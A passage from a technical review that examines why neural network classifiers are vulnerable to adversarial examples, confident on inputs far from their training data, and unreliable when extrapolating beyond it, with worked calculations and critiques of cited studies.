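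### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues propose that the perturbations exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of −1 and +1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an adversary applies the worst permitted perturbation to each x. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful helps classify ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse its relationship to the label. Ordinary training does not discourage such features, since using any pattern that predicts the label can lower the loss.

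To test this, they built a training set in which only fragile features pointed to the given labels. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked another class as a target, added a small perturbation that made an ordinarily trained network predict that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for instance. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test set with its correct labels.

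| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, targets chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs visibly look like will call the dogs in the test set cats and get them wrong. The 43.7% accuracy in the last row must therefore come from patterns in the perturbations, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary images of the target classes.

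Ilyas and colleagues also used an adversarially trained network (one trained on perturbed images) to produce a new version of each training image that kept only what this network responds to. Ordinary training on the new images gave good accuracy and substantial robustness on the original test set. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, accuracy remained good but robustness almost vanished. The training method was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the data.

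Their account explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks that learn from the same kind of data will pick up many of the same fragile features. They trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from these images.

A classifier can become more accurate by using a feature that a tiny change can reverse. Suppose one feature averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.01 or −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Alone, the large feature predicts the class 84% of the time and the tiny one 98%. The most accurate linear classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 400. Its typical output for the positive class is 1 + 400 ×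 0.01 = 5. Lowering the tiny feature by 0.02 takes the output down to −3, which flips the prediction. This is a tilted boundary in Tanay and Griffin's sense, but here the tilt raises the accuracy from 84% to nearly 99%, so it isn't a sign of overfitting. Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilt that improves accuracy from tilt that does not.

Goh pointed out that when the experiment's targets are random, the perturbations may leak a little robust information about the target class, and he obtained a little test accuracy from this leak alone. The objection is weaker when the targets are fixed, because the robust features then point to the wrong class. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and claim only that fragile features are one sufficient cause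 of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for the examples that fragile features do not cause. These are blind spots of one particular set of weights and have no counterpart in the data.

Some researchers also dispute that the features are invisible to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that perturbations contain traces people can recognise, and that these traces explain both why perturbations transfer between models and why training on relabelled images works. If this is right, the features are not what they were thought to be, but they still carry information about the classes.

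*What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (Thesing, Antun and Hansen, 2019) goes further and conjectures that networks learn a "false structure" in place of the one people use. Its thought experiment is a training set in which every picture of a fire truck also contains a small blue line. A learner that relies on the line gets every training image right but fails on fire trucks without it. Thesing and colleagues add that the false structure is simpler, and therefore easier to learn and learnable from less data. The relabelled-data experiment supports the idea that a network can use a signal that people don't. It does not show that this signal is simpler or that the network learns it instead of the visible one, and ordinary networks may well use both.

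### More features than dimensions

The fragility could also come from how a network stores its features. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates all those that overlap with it. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active. An adversary can activate many features at once, with signs chosen so that their effects on one target feature add up.

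*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tests this in a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. We can estimate the size of the effect by assuming that the 100 directions have length 1 and spread evenly over the 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps of any one direction with all 100, including itself, then sum to 100/20 = 5. So before the final bias and ReLU, a perturbation of a given length can move the target feature √5 ≈ 2.2 times as far as it could if no directions overlapped.

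Gorton and Lewis first changed the amount of superposition. They trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time, because models store more features when the features are sparser. The models that stored more features per hidden unit were more vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as the average input, except for a dip where the model arranged its features in opposite pairs. They then changed robustness by training new models on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. These models stored fewer features per unit at the same level of sparsity, and in the models they compared, the average interference was half as large. So in the toy model, superposition and robustness affect each other.

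For ResNet18 they could test only one direction, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in a real network. Nobody can measure it directly either, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features, and took poor reconstruction as a sign of superposition. Reconstruction was better for more robust ResNet18s. In a separate measurement, a strong iterative attack raised the average number of active dictionary features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the single-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

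The results for ResNet18 have another plausible explanation. Ilyas and colleagues hold that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features. If so, the network has fewer features left to store, and an autoencoder can reconstruct its activations more easily. Better reconstruction would then be a consequence of robustness, without superposition having caused the fragility. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot tell how much of real networks' vulnerability is due to superposition.

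### Why training settles on fragile solutions

A robust solution may still exist. Goodfellow and colleagues note that, by the universal approximation theorem, a network with a hidden layer can represent functions that stay constant around each training point, but that ordinary training doesn't require it to learn one. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution for which some classifiers are perfectly accurate and robust, but training with any standard loss leads to one that is accurate and fragile.

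Even in a linear model, gradient descent can find a solution that fits the training data but is easy to flip with a small perturbation. Suppose the training inputs are k points at right angles to one another, each at distance R from the origin, with labels of −1 and +1. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero weights, only ever adds multiples of the training inputs to the weight vector w. It ends with w equal to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label and divided by R². This gives exactly the right output at every training point. But every point contributes to w, so a perturbation can combine small changes along all of them. Subtracting slightly more than 1/k of the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, from any positive example makes its output negative. The length of this perturbation is only about R/√k. With 100 points that is R/10, although the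 points are 1.4R apart and a classifier that picked the nearest training point would withstand changes of up to 0.7R. The same perturbation flips every positive example, much like a universal perturbation.

Frei, Vardi and co-authors prove that when two-layer ReLU networks are trained on data in well-separated, nearly orthogonal clusters, gradient descent with very small steps reaches networks that generalise well but that small perturbations can fool. This happens even though robust networks that fit the same data exist, and even when the network has more parameters than the data require. The assumption about the data is the result's main weakness, because photographs do not form such clusters.

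### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations can be true together, because they answer different questions. The sum over many inputs explains how an invisible change can have a large effect, but not why the weights are arranged so that this effect exceeds the margin. Fragile features, tilt and the bias of gradient descent could together explain that arrangement. The data contain weak but predictive patterns, tilting the boundary towards them lowers the loss, and gradient descent does not favour a more robust alternative. The theorem about random networks shows that the sensitivity is present before training. The same network can also have tilt that does not improve accuracy, which could account for the adversarial examples that do not transfer.

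Superposition and fragile features can occur together, since a network that uses thousands of weak patterns may have to overlap them to fit them all. If overlap is the main cause, a network with more room for the same features should be more robust. But if the features themselves are fragile, extra room will not help unless training also discourages the network from using them.

Two claims do conflict with the rest. The claim that errors lie in isolated pockets does not fit the wide adversarial regions that Goodfellow and colleagues observed, or the transfer of adversarial examples between networks with no training data in common. Fragility also cannot follow from the geometry of the input space alone, because Ilyas and colleagues made networks much more robust on the same test images just by editing the training set.

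## Why are classifiers confident about inputs far from their data?

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network would confidently assign to a class, although a person would not recognise anything in them. They called these fooling images. Their search started from random noise or simple patterns, whereas an adversarial perturbation starts from a photograph that the network classifies correctly.

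### Fooling images

The search used an evolutionary algorithm that kept the best image so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one at random, changed it slightly and ran the network on the new version. If the network gave the new image a higher confidence for some class than that class's current best, the new image replaced the old one. The algorithm needed only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

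Nguyen and colleagues ran the search in two ways. In one, every pixel could change independently, and the images looked like television static. In the other, a small auxiliary network computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition.

On LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, both static and patterned images reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, though they looked nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. The median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although for 45 of the 1,000 classes the search found static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. Many of them contained some features of their class, such as the orange of a starfish on the blue of water, or a baseball's red stitching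 on white. An image needs only the features that distinguish its class from the others to score highly.

Several networks shared some of these features. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random initial weights assigned the same class to 64% of the patterned images evolved on one of them, but both did so with at least 99% confidence for only 6% of the images.

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a simpler search that starts from a black canvas, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and keeps the change if it raises the confidence. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes. A query is one run of the network on a candidate image.

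| Network | Static, 8,000 queries per class | Static, 50,000 queries per class | Black canvas, 50,000 queries per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

AlexNet therefore appeared to resist static mostly because the search had not been extensive enough. In the images that started from a black canvas, typically less than 4% of the canvas changed.

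It is unclear how much retraining on fooling images helps. Nguyen and colleagues added the images to the training set as an extra class, trained a new network and ran the search again. On ImageNet, the median confidence of the patterned images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, fifteen rounds of this made no difference. Gupta and colleagues tried a similar test on AlexNet but retrained only the last layer, which may be why the median fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%.

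Models that match images with text have the same weakness. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023), Freiberger, Kun and colleagues found single images that CLIP scored as a good match for many unrelated captions. Some images that fool CLIP may be quite fragile. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026), an attack on CLIP with almost empty images succeeded 93.8% of the time, but only 14.1% after JPEG compression and 4.7% after cropping to the central 90%. Images that stop fooling CLIP after such small edits probably occupy narrow parts of the input space.

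Nguyen and colleagues proposed a different explanation for their own images. A classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, including the parts without training examples. The region that belongs to a class may therefore be far larger than the area its examples occupy, and the classifier can be highly confident about an image deep inside that region even if the image resembles none of the examples. Hein and colleagues proved that such regions exist for ReLU networks and that confidence in them approaches certainty.

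### Every ray ends in one linear region

Multiplying an input x by a growing scale α moves it along a ray from the origin. The network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a region therefore can't return to it, so after finitely many crossings it stays in one region for good.

In this last region the logits are αVx + a, where V and a no longer change. Write v_k for the row of V that belongs to class k. The gap between the logits of classes k and l is

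f_k(αx) − f_l(αx) = α (v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l).

Suppose that v_k·x is larger for class k than for any other class. Then the gap between k and every other class eventually grows in proportion to α. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(f_k) gives

p_k = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−(f_k − f_l)) over all other classes l).

As the gaps grow, every term in the sum shrinks to zero and p_k tends to 1.

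For example, with two classes and a gap of 0.5α, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5α)), which is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. The input contains no more evidence for the class at scale 20 than at scale 1.

The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest v_k·x. When their rows of V differ, this happens only on a flat surface with zero volume, which is why the theorem holds for almost every direction. When the rows are identical, the classes tie throughout the region, so Hein and colleagues assume that no region has identical rows. They consider this a very weak assumption for a normally trained network, but the toy functions f and g from the first section show that it matters. A classifier with logits f(x) and 0 is 50% confident at every x beyond 2, because both logits are constant there and their rows are identical. If we replace f with g, which gives the same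 outputs on all the training data, the gap between the logits at x = 10 is 8 and the confidence is 99.97%.

*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) shows that the probabilities also become less sensitive to small changes in the input far along the ray. With two classes, the derivative of the confidence p with respect to the gap is p(1 − p), which is about 0.24 at a gap of 0.5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. A classifier's prediction can therefore be wrong even when small changes in the input barely affect its confidence.

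### Measurements on ordinarily trained networks

Hein and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and measured its confidence on other inputs. They made the noise images from random pixels and from photographs with shuffled pixels, then blurred them and stretched the contrast. For the optimised noise, they changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to maximise the network's confidence. The last column gives the results of accepting only inputs above a confidence threshold that 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images pass.

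| Input | Mean confidence | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.76 | 72% |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 78% |
| Smoothed noise | 0.83 | 82% |
| Optimised noise | 1.00 | 100% |

Average confidence was lower on unfamiliar images than on test images, but not by enough to tell the two apart. A network trained on MNIST was less confident, averaging 0.46 on smoothed noise and 0.49 on greyscale photographs, but its confidence on optimised noise was also 1.00. So a network can have low confidence on most noise images and still have very high confidence on others close to them.

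Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem's construction by multiplying uniform random noise by a growing factor. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network, 1.5 for the MNIST network and 28.1 for the network trained on house numbers.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. If black is 0 and white is 1, a photograph with a single white pixel stops being a valid image when it is multiplied by any factor above 1. Hein and colleagues therefore set every value above 1 in the scaled noise back to 1. The CIFAR-10 network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the resulting images. With a factor of 8.1, every noise value above about 0.12 ends up at 1, so about 88% of the values in such an image are at the maximum. The effect can therefore survive within the valid range,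 but this test shows it only for one unusual kind of image.

The theorem also gives no distance at which high confidence begins. If the gap in the example grew by 0.0001 per unit of scale instead of 0.5, confidence would not reach 99.3% until scale 50,000. Before the ray enters its last region, confidence can rise and fall many times.

The proof requires a piecewise-affine network, so it doesn't cover smooth activations. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution that results about ReLU do not automatically extend to smooth ones. They trained 15 small networks with the smooth activation GELU to fit a parabola, and the outputs of 14 grew without bound on both sides of the training interval. GELU classifiers may well become overconfident far from their data too.

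Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a fixed size for each input, is another way to avoid the theorem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) shows that confidence can tend to 1 only if the logit gaps become infinite, and points out that layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation does not bound them, because it controls the size of activations only on the training data. But bounded logits still allow high confidence, since a gap of 10 is enough for 99.995%. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that no single bound holds for all the normalised networks that minimise a given training loss, so the size of the outputs depends on which network training finds.

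Gupta and colleagues found ViT-B/16 the easiest of the three networks to fool, even though it uses both GELU and layer normalisation. Logits growing without limit therefore can't be the only cause of fooling images. High confidence is unavoidable under the theorem for almost all ReLU classifiers when inputs are unbounded, but it also occurred in the experiments on valid images, in networks that the theorem does not cover.

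### Miscalibration on familiar inputs

A classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that many networks of the time were miscalibrated on ordinary test data. For example, a 110-layer ResNet was overconfident on CIFAR-100.

Overconfidence on ordinary test data is a different problem from confidence far from the data, and the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had both. On its own test images, its mean confidence was 94.9% and its accuracy 91.1%, a gap of about 4 percentage points. On images of house numbers, its mean confidence was 80%, though no answer could be correct because none of its ten classes is a digit. A network could have no gap on its own test images and still be confident on house numbers.

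The usual remedy for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax, with T chosen to give the best probabilities on held-out images from the same source as the training data. Far from the data, confidence still tends to 1, but more slowly. In the two-class example, T = 10 reduces the gap from 0.5α to 0.05α, so the confidence reaches 99.3% at scale 100 instead of 10. It also reduces the confidence of a familiar input with a gap of 5 from 99.3% to 62%. With two classes, no value of T changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so temperature scaling cannot make a confidence threshold better at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

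*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* proves, under similar assumptions, that several more elaborate measures of uncertainty also converge to fixed values far from the data, including measures that combine several ReLU networks. Combining networks can still lower confidence when their predictions differ. For example, if two networks each assign 100% to a different class, the average is 50% for each class. But Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of three networks with different architectures, and still reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

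*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models are consistently underconfident on data like their training data. Recalibrating them after training helped less as inputs became less like the training data, and in extreme cases made their calibration worse. One likely reason is that correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, which also widens the logit gaps on unfamiliar inputs.

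## What does a network predict beyond the range of its data?

The softmax keeps a classifier's probabilities between 0 and 1, however large its logits grow. In regression, the output is itself the prediction, so its error can be as large as the output. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (Kumar, 2025) gives the example of soil that settles under a new building, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The settlement after t years is 100(1 − e^(−t/2)) mm, which is 63 mm after two years and 99.3 mm after ten.

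Kumar trained three networks on 20 measurements from the first two years. Each had two hidden layers of 32 units, and they differed only in their activation function: ReLU, tanh or sigmoid. Tanh and sigmoid are S-shaped and level off at both ends. All three networks fitted the measurements with a typical error of 2 to 3 mm.

| Activation | Prediction for year 10 | Typical error, years 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
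| ReLU | about 290 mm | 104 mm |
| Tanh and sigmoid | 60 to 61 mm | 32 mm |

The networks fit the measurements almost equally well, but one prediction is nearly three times too high and the others are 39% too low.

### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

The data may determine the slope of a ReLU network's last straight piece poorly. The true settlement curve rises by 18 mm a year at year 2, and its tangent there would reach about 210 mm at year 10. To reach 290 mm, the network's prediction must rise by about 28 mm a year on average. If the last piece covers a few months of data, an extra 10 mm a year changes the fit by only a few millimetres, but it adds 80 mm over the next eight years.

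To predict the slope, we need to know which of the many well-fitting functions training finds. For very wide networks there is a theory. When gradient descent corrects the output at a training input x_i, it also changes the output at any other input x, because both depend on the same parameters. The change at x is proportional to the error at x_i times K(x, x_i), the dot product of the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the parameters. In the limit of infinite width, with suitably scaled random initial weights and infinitely small steps, K stays fixed during training. This fixed K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Training on the squared error until it converges then gives, on average over the initial weights, the prediction

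m(x) = a_1 K(x, x_1) + … + a_n K(x, x_n).

The coefficients are a = K⁻¹y, where y lists the n targets and K, written without arguments, is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. These coefficients make m match every target. They don't depend on x, so the prediction far from the data depends on how K(x, x_i) behaves there.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, used this theory to study ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Take any direction v and move along it from the origin. The theorem states that the slope of the prediction between tv and (t + h)v,

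[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h,

converges to a constant as t grows, and that its distance from the constant shrinks at a rate of 1/t. The constant depends on the direction and on the training data.

This does not follow from the finite number of linear regions, because an infinitely wide network can have infinitely many kinks. A rough calculation explains the rate. At the point tv, a unit with weights w and bias b receives t(w·v) + b, whose sign stops changing once t exceeds |b| / |w·v|. If w·v has a standard Gaussian distribution and |b| = 1, at most about 8% of the units can still switch beyond t = 10, and 0.8% beyond t = 100.

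Real networks have finite width, and their kernel changes during training, so the theorem needs experimental support. Guo, He and Morel note in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) that the best trained networks consistently outperform versions with a fixed random kernel. Xu and co-authors trained finite networks of various depths and widths, with various learning rates and batch sizes, and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variance.

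This test is lenient by itself, because a straight line also explains 99.3% of the variance of x² between x = 1 and x = 2. The errors on curved targets are stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues' networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots, but extrapolated linear functions well across many training settings. With suitable settings, they also extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. That function has corners, but it is linear along every ray from the origin, because doubling all the inputs doubles the sum.

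### When the straight line is correct

Even if the target is linear, a ReLU network may extrapolate it incorrectly. Suppose the target is y = x and all training inputs are positive. The functions x and ReLU(x) both fit the data perfectly, but at x = −5 the first gives −5 and the second gives 0. Linear regression does not have this problem because it cannot represent ReLU(x).

Xu and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer learns a linear target β·x in d dimensions exactly, for all inputs, if its training set contains d orthogonal inputs and their negatives. Linear regression would need only the d orthogonal inputs.

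A second theorem gives a more practical condition, which doesn't require the data to be chosen so carefully. The region that the training inputs come from must contain a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. The network's prediction then converges to β·x at every input x, however far away, as the number of training examples grows.

In experiments by Xu and co-authors, extrapolation error was small when the training data covered all directions. It was much larger when they restricted some input dimensions to values of one sign or held one dimension constant. Many raw real-world inputs don't cover all directions, because quantities such as loads and pixel values are never negative. Correlated features can also leave directions uncovered. Xu and co-authors give the example of a photograph collection that shows camels only in deserts, so the training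 data contains no camels in other settings.

### Tanh and sigmoid networks level off

A tanh unit approaches 1 or −1 exponentially fast. For large z, the difference between tanh(z) and 1 is about 2e^(−2z). In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove that the prediction of any tanh or sigmoid network with one input and one output also converges exponentially fast, to one constant as the input x goes to plus infinity and to another as x goes to minus infinity.

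The proof covers only the limit of infinite x, so the theorem does not determine how soon this happens. In the paper's informal version, the network approaches a constant at the border of the training domain, which goes beyond what the proof shows. A unit tanh(0.01x) is still almost linear at x = 20 and reaches 0.995 only at x = 300. If such a unit has a large output weight, the prediction can keep changing far beyond the data.

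The constant can also be far from the values at the edge of the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, where the largest target is 9. The network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The final level is a sum of output weights, which training adjusts to fit the curve inside the range.

When the target is bounded, a bounded network's error is bounded too, but it can still be large. In the settlement example, the true curve levels off at 100 mm and the tanh network levels off at about 60 mm, so the prediction is 39% too low even though its general shape is right. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated tanh targets well only if the training range was wide enough, which presumably means that it has to include some of the levelling off.

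They also tried the activation z² on quadratic targets. Networks with one hidden layer extrapolated well, but deeper ones did not, because each extra layer doubles the degree of the polynomial the network computes. So an activation that resembles the target is not enough for good extrapolation if the network can combine it into functions that grow much faster than the target.

### GELU networks grow on both sides

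A GELU unit computes zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The output is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. One might therefore expect a GELU network to grow on one side of the data and level off on the other.

Rocha and colleagues explain why networks that fit a parabola usually grow on both sides. Units with positive input weights grow to the right, and those with negative weights grow to the left. The simplest case is the sum of two opposite units, xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x), which is close to |x| when x is far from zero.

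Their measurements on a trained network agree with this. Of its 64 hidden units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative. The output had a slope of 5.50 far to the right and −5.93 far to the left, close to the parabola's slopes of 6 and −6 at the edges of the training range. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, while x² is 40,000. Only one of their 15 networks had an output that did not grow on both sides. All its input weights were positive, and it fit worst among the networks of its width.

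A GELU network therefore has the same problem far from the data as a ReLU network, even though its graph has no kinks. It can do better closer to the data. Between −6 and 6, twice the training range, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did.

### One layer normalisation bounds the average prediction

For ReLU networks without normalisation, K(x, x_i) can grow in proportion to the length of x. With a single training example, the average prediction is m(x) = y_1 K(x, x_1) / K(x_1, x_1), which grows without limit along the ray through x_1 unless the target y_1 is zero.

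Ziomek and colleagues prove that one layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network guarantees a constant C such that K(x, x) ≤ C for every input x, however distant. This is because the normalisation divides out the size of the activations. The result holds for ReLU and, in an extended version, for GELU.

The bound on the prediction follows in a few steps. Write K(x, x') as a dot product ψ(x)·ψ(x'), where ψ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Then m(x) = ψ(x)·u, with u = a_1 ψ(x_1) + … + a_n ψ(x_n). Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix K, and assume that it is above zero. The two vectors satisfy

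‖ψ(x)‖² = K(x, x) ≤ C

‖u‖² = aᵀKa = yᵀK⁻¹y ≤ ‖y‖² / λ ≤ n (max|y|)² / λ.

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so for every input x

|m(x)| ≤ max|y| √(Cn/λ).

The paper prints a different bound, n √(C max|y| / λ), which cannot be right because multiplying every target by 100 multiplies m(x) by 100 but the printed bound by only 10. Suppose there is one training example with a target of 100, and the normalisation comes directly after the first linear layer. Then K(x, x) = C for every input, so λ = C and the printed bound is 10, but the average prediction at the training input is 100. The bound max|y| √(Cn/λ) gives 100. The proof uses √(n max|y|) for the length of y instead of max|y| √n, and 1/√λ for the norm of K⁻¹ instead of 1/λ. These errors do not affect the main conclusion that a finite bound exists.

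Even the corrected bound is loose when there are many examples. The eigenvalues of K average at most C, so λ cannot exceed C and the bound is at least √n times the largest target. With 10,000 examples, it allows predictions 100 times as large as any target. The bound applies to the average prediction over random initial weights, so a single trained network could exceed it.

The bound also relies on the training procedure, since no single bound covers all the normalised networks that minimise a given training loss. Ziomek and colleagues prove this by building a normalised network that imitates an unnormalised one. Let z be a number computed inside an unnormalised network. Insert a layer that outputs M, z, −z and −M for some large M, and normalise these four numbers. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is √((M² + z²)/2), which hardly depends on z while z is much smaller than M.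 After the normalisation, the next layer uses ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z to put the number back together and multiplies it by M/√2. The result is

zM / √(M² + z²).

With M = 1,000, the new layers turn 2 into 1.999996 and 100 into 99.5, and their output never exceeds 1,000. If z stays below 2 on the training data, the fit hardly changes. We can raise the limit on the output as far as we like by increasing M.

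In experiments with ordinary finite networks, normalisation prevented runaway predictions. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training data, the predictions continued in straight lines without normalisation and soon levelled off with it, wherever in the network it was placed. Levelling off is wrong for the straight line, which the unnormalised network continued correctly.

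They also predicted a structural property of proteins from nine physical and chemical measurements, training the models on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and testing them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the networks with normalisation reached an R² of 0.50 and those without it reached 0.31, although both were almost equally accurate on small proteins. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, reached only 0.27. Its predictions are normally bounded too, because each tree returns one of a fixed set of values, so boundedness alone can't explain the normalised networks' advantage.

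### Does exact extrapolation require the right mechanism?

Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. On this view, a model's accuracy within the training range is not evidence that it will be accurate beyond it.

One of their experiments separates the effect of more data from that of a larger network. They trained networks with one hidden layer of twelve ReLU units on evenly spaced points of x² between −3 and 3. Increasing the number of points from 5 to 150 reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of kinks the networks actually used rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement therefore came from placing the kinks better.

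More data can't remove the error altogether. Twelve kinks divide the range into 13 pieces. If the pieces have equal width h, the best straight line on each has a maximum error of h²/8, or about 0.027 for h = 6/13. More units would reduce this error, but they would not make the network curve upwards outside the range. Even a perfect fit up to x = 3 ends with a slope of 6, so a straight continuation gives 27 at x = 6, where x² is 36.

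The claim also predicts when extrapolation succeeds. The function |x| consists of two straight pieces, and Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around its corner extrapolates it with almost no error. The theorem on linear targets is also consistent with the claim.

But a ReLU network that can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth will not produce the other 47 if the training data cover only three. Rocha and co-authors therefore also require the data to determine the right function within the class, which for a ReLU network means that every corner of the target lies inside the training range. Training can fail even then, as it did with Gamst and Walker's sawtooth.

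The claim is close to true by definition if generalising means being exactly right everywhere, since such a model computes the target function. It is too strong if generalising means being accurate enough to be useful. The GELU network followed the parabola fairly well at twice the training range without computing x², and the normalised networks explained half of the variance on larger proteins, although nothing suggests that they had learned the underlying mechanism.

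### Why data cannot settle the question

Dakhmouche and Gorji call extrapolation an ill-posed problem. Functions such as f and g can agree on any amount of data from the training range and still differ outside it, so the choice between them must depend on something other than the data.

The architecture and the training procedure determine how a neural network extrapolates from its data. Guo and colleagues start from a formula by Domingos that also holds for finite networks, in the limit of small training steps. In this formula, the final output at x is the initial output plus the sum of the corrections made during training. Each correction is based on the error at a training input x_i, weighted by K(x, x_i) at that stage of training. The targets affect the output only through these errors. How much each correction changes the output at a distant x depends on the network and on the path that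 training took.

Changing the architecture replaces one assumption with another. Dakhmouche and Gorji combined sigmoid subnetworks of different depths and compared the result with a standard network. Outside the training range, the mean squared error fell from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave but rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh curve. The improvement on the sine wave can't continue indefinitely far from the training range, because a sum of sigmoid networks also levels off eventually.

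A known physical law helps a network extrapolate only if training enforces the law in the range where we need predictions. Kumar trained a network on ten measurements of a damped oscillation and penalized it for violating the equation of motion at 30 points between 0 and 1 second. The network matched the true solution up to 1 second, but drifted away after that, where the penalty no longer applied, and had lost the oscillation by 2 seconds.

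We can instead build the law into the form of the prediction. If we assume that settlement follows S(1 − e^(−αt)), two exact measurements determine both unknowns. The values after one and two years, 39.35 and 63.21 mm, have a ratio of 1.606, which equals 1 + e^(−α). This gives α = 0.5 and S = 100, so the predicted settlement for year 10 is 99.3 mm. The prediction depends on the assumption that the same equation holds for all ten years. If the soil began to drain differently in year 3, we could not tell from the first two years' measurements.

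## Do image and text models become erratic or cautious on unfamiliar inputs?

The regression networks in the last section mostly had only a few inputs, while images and text have thousands. For these larger inputs, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a more orderly pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to drift towards a constant close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input.

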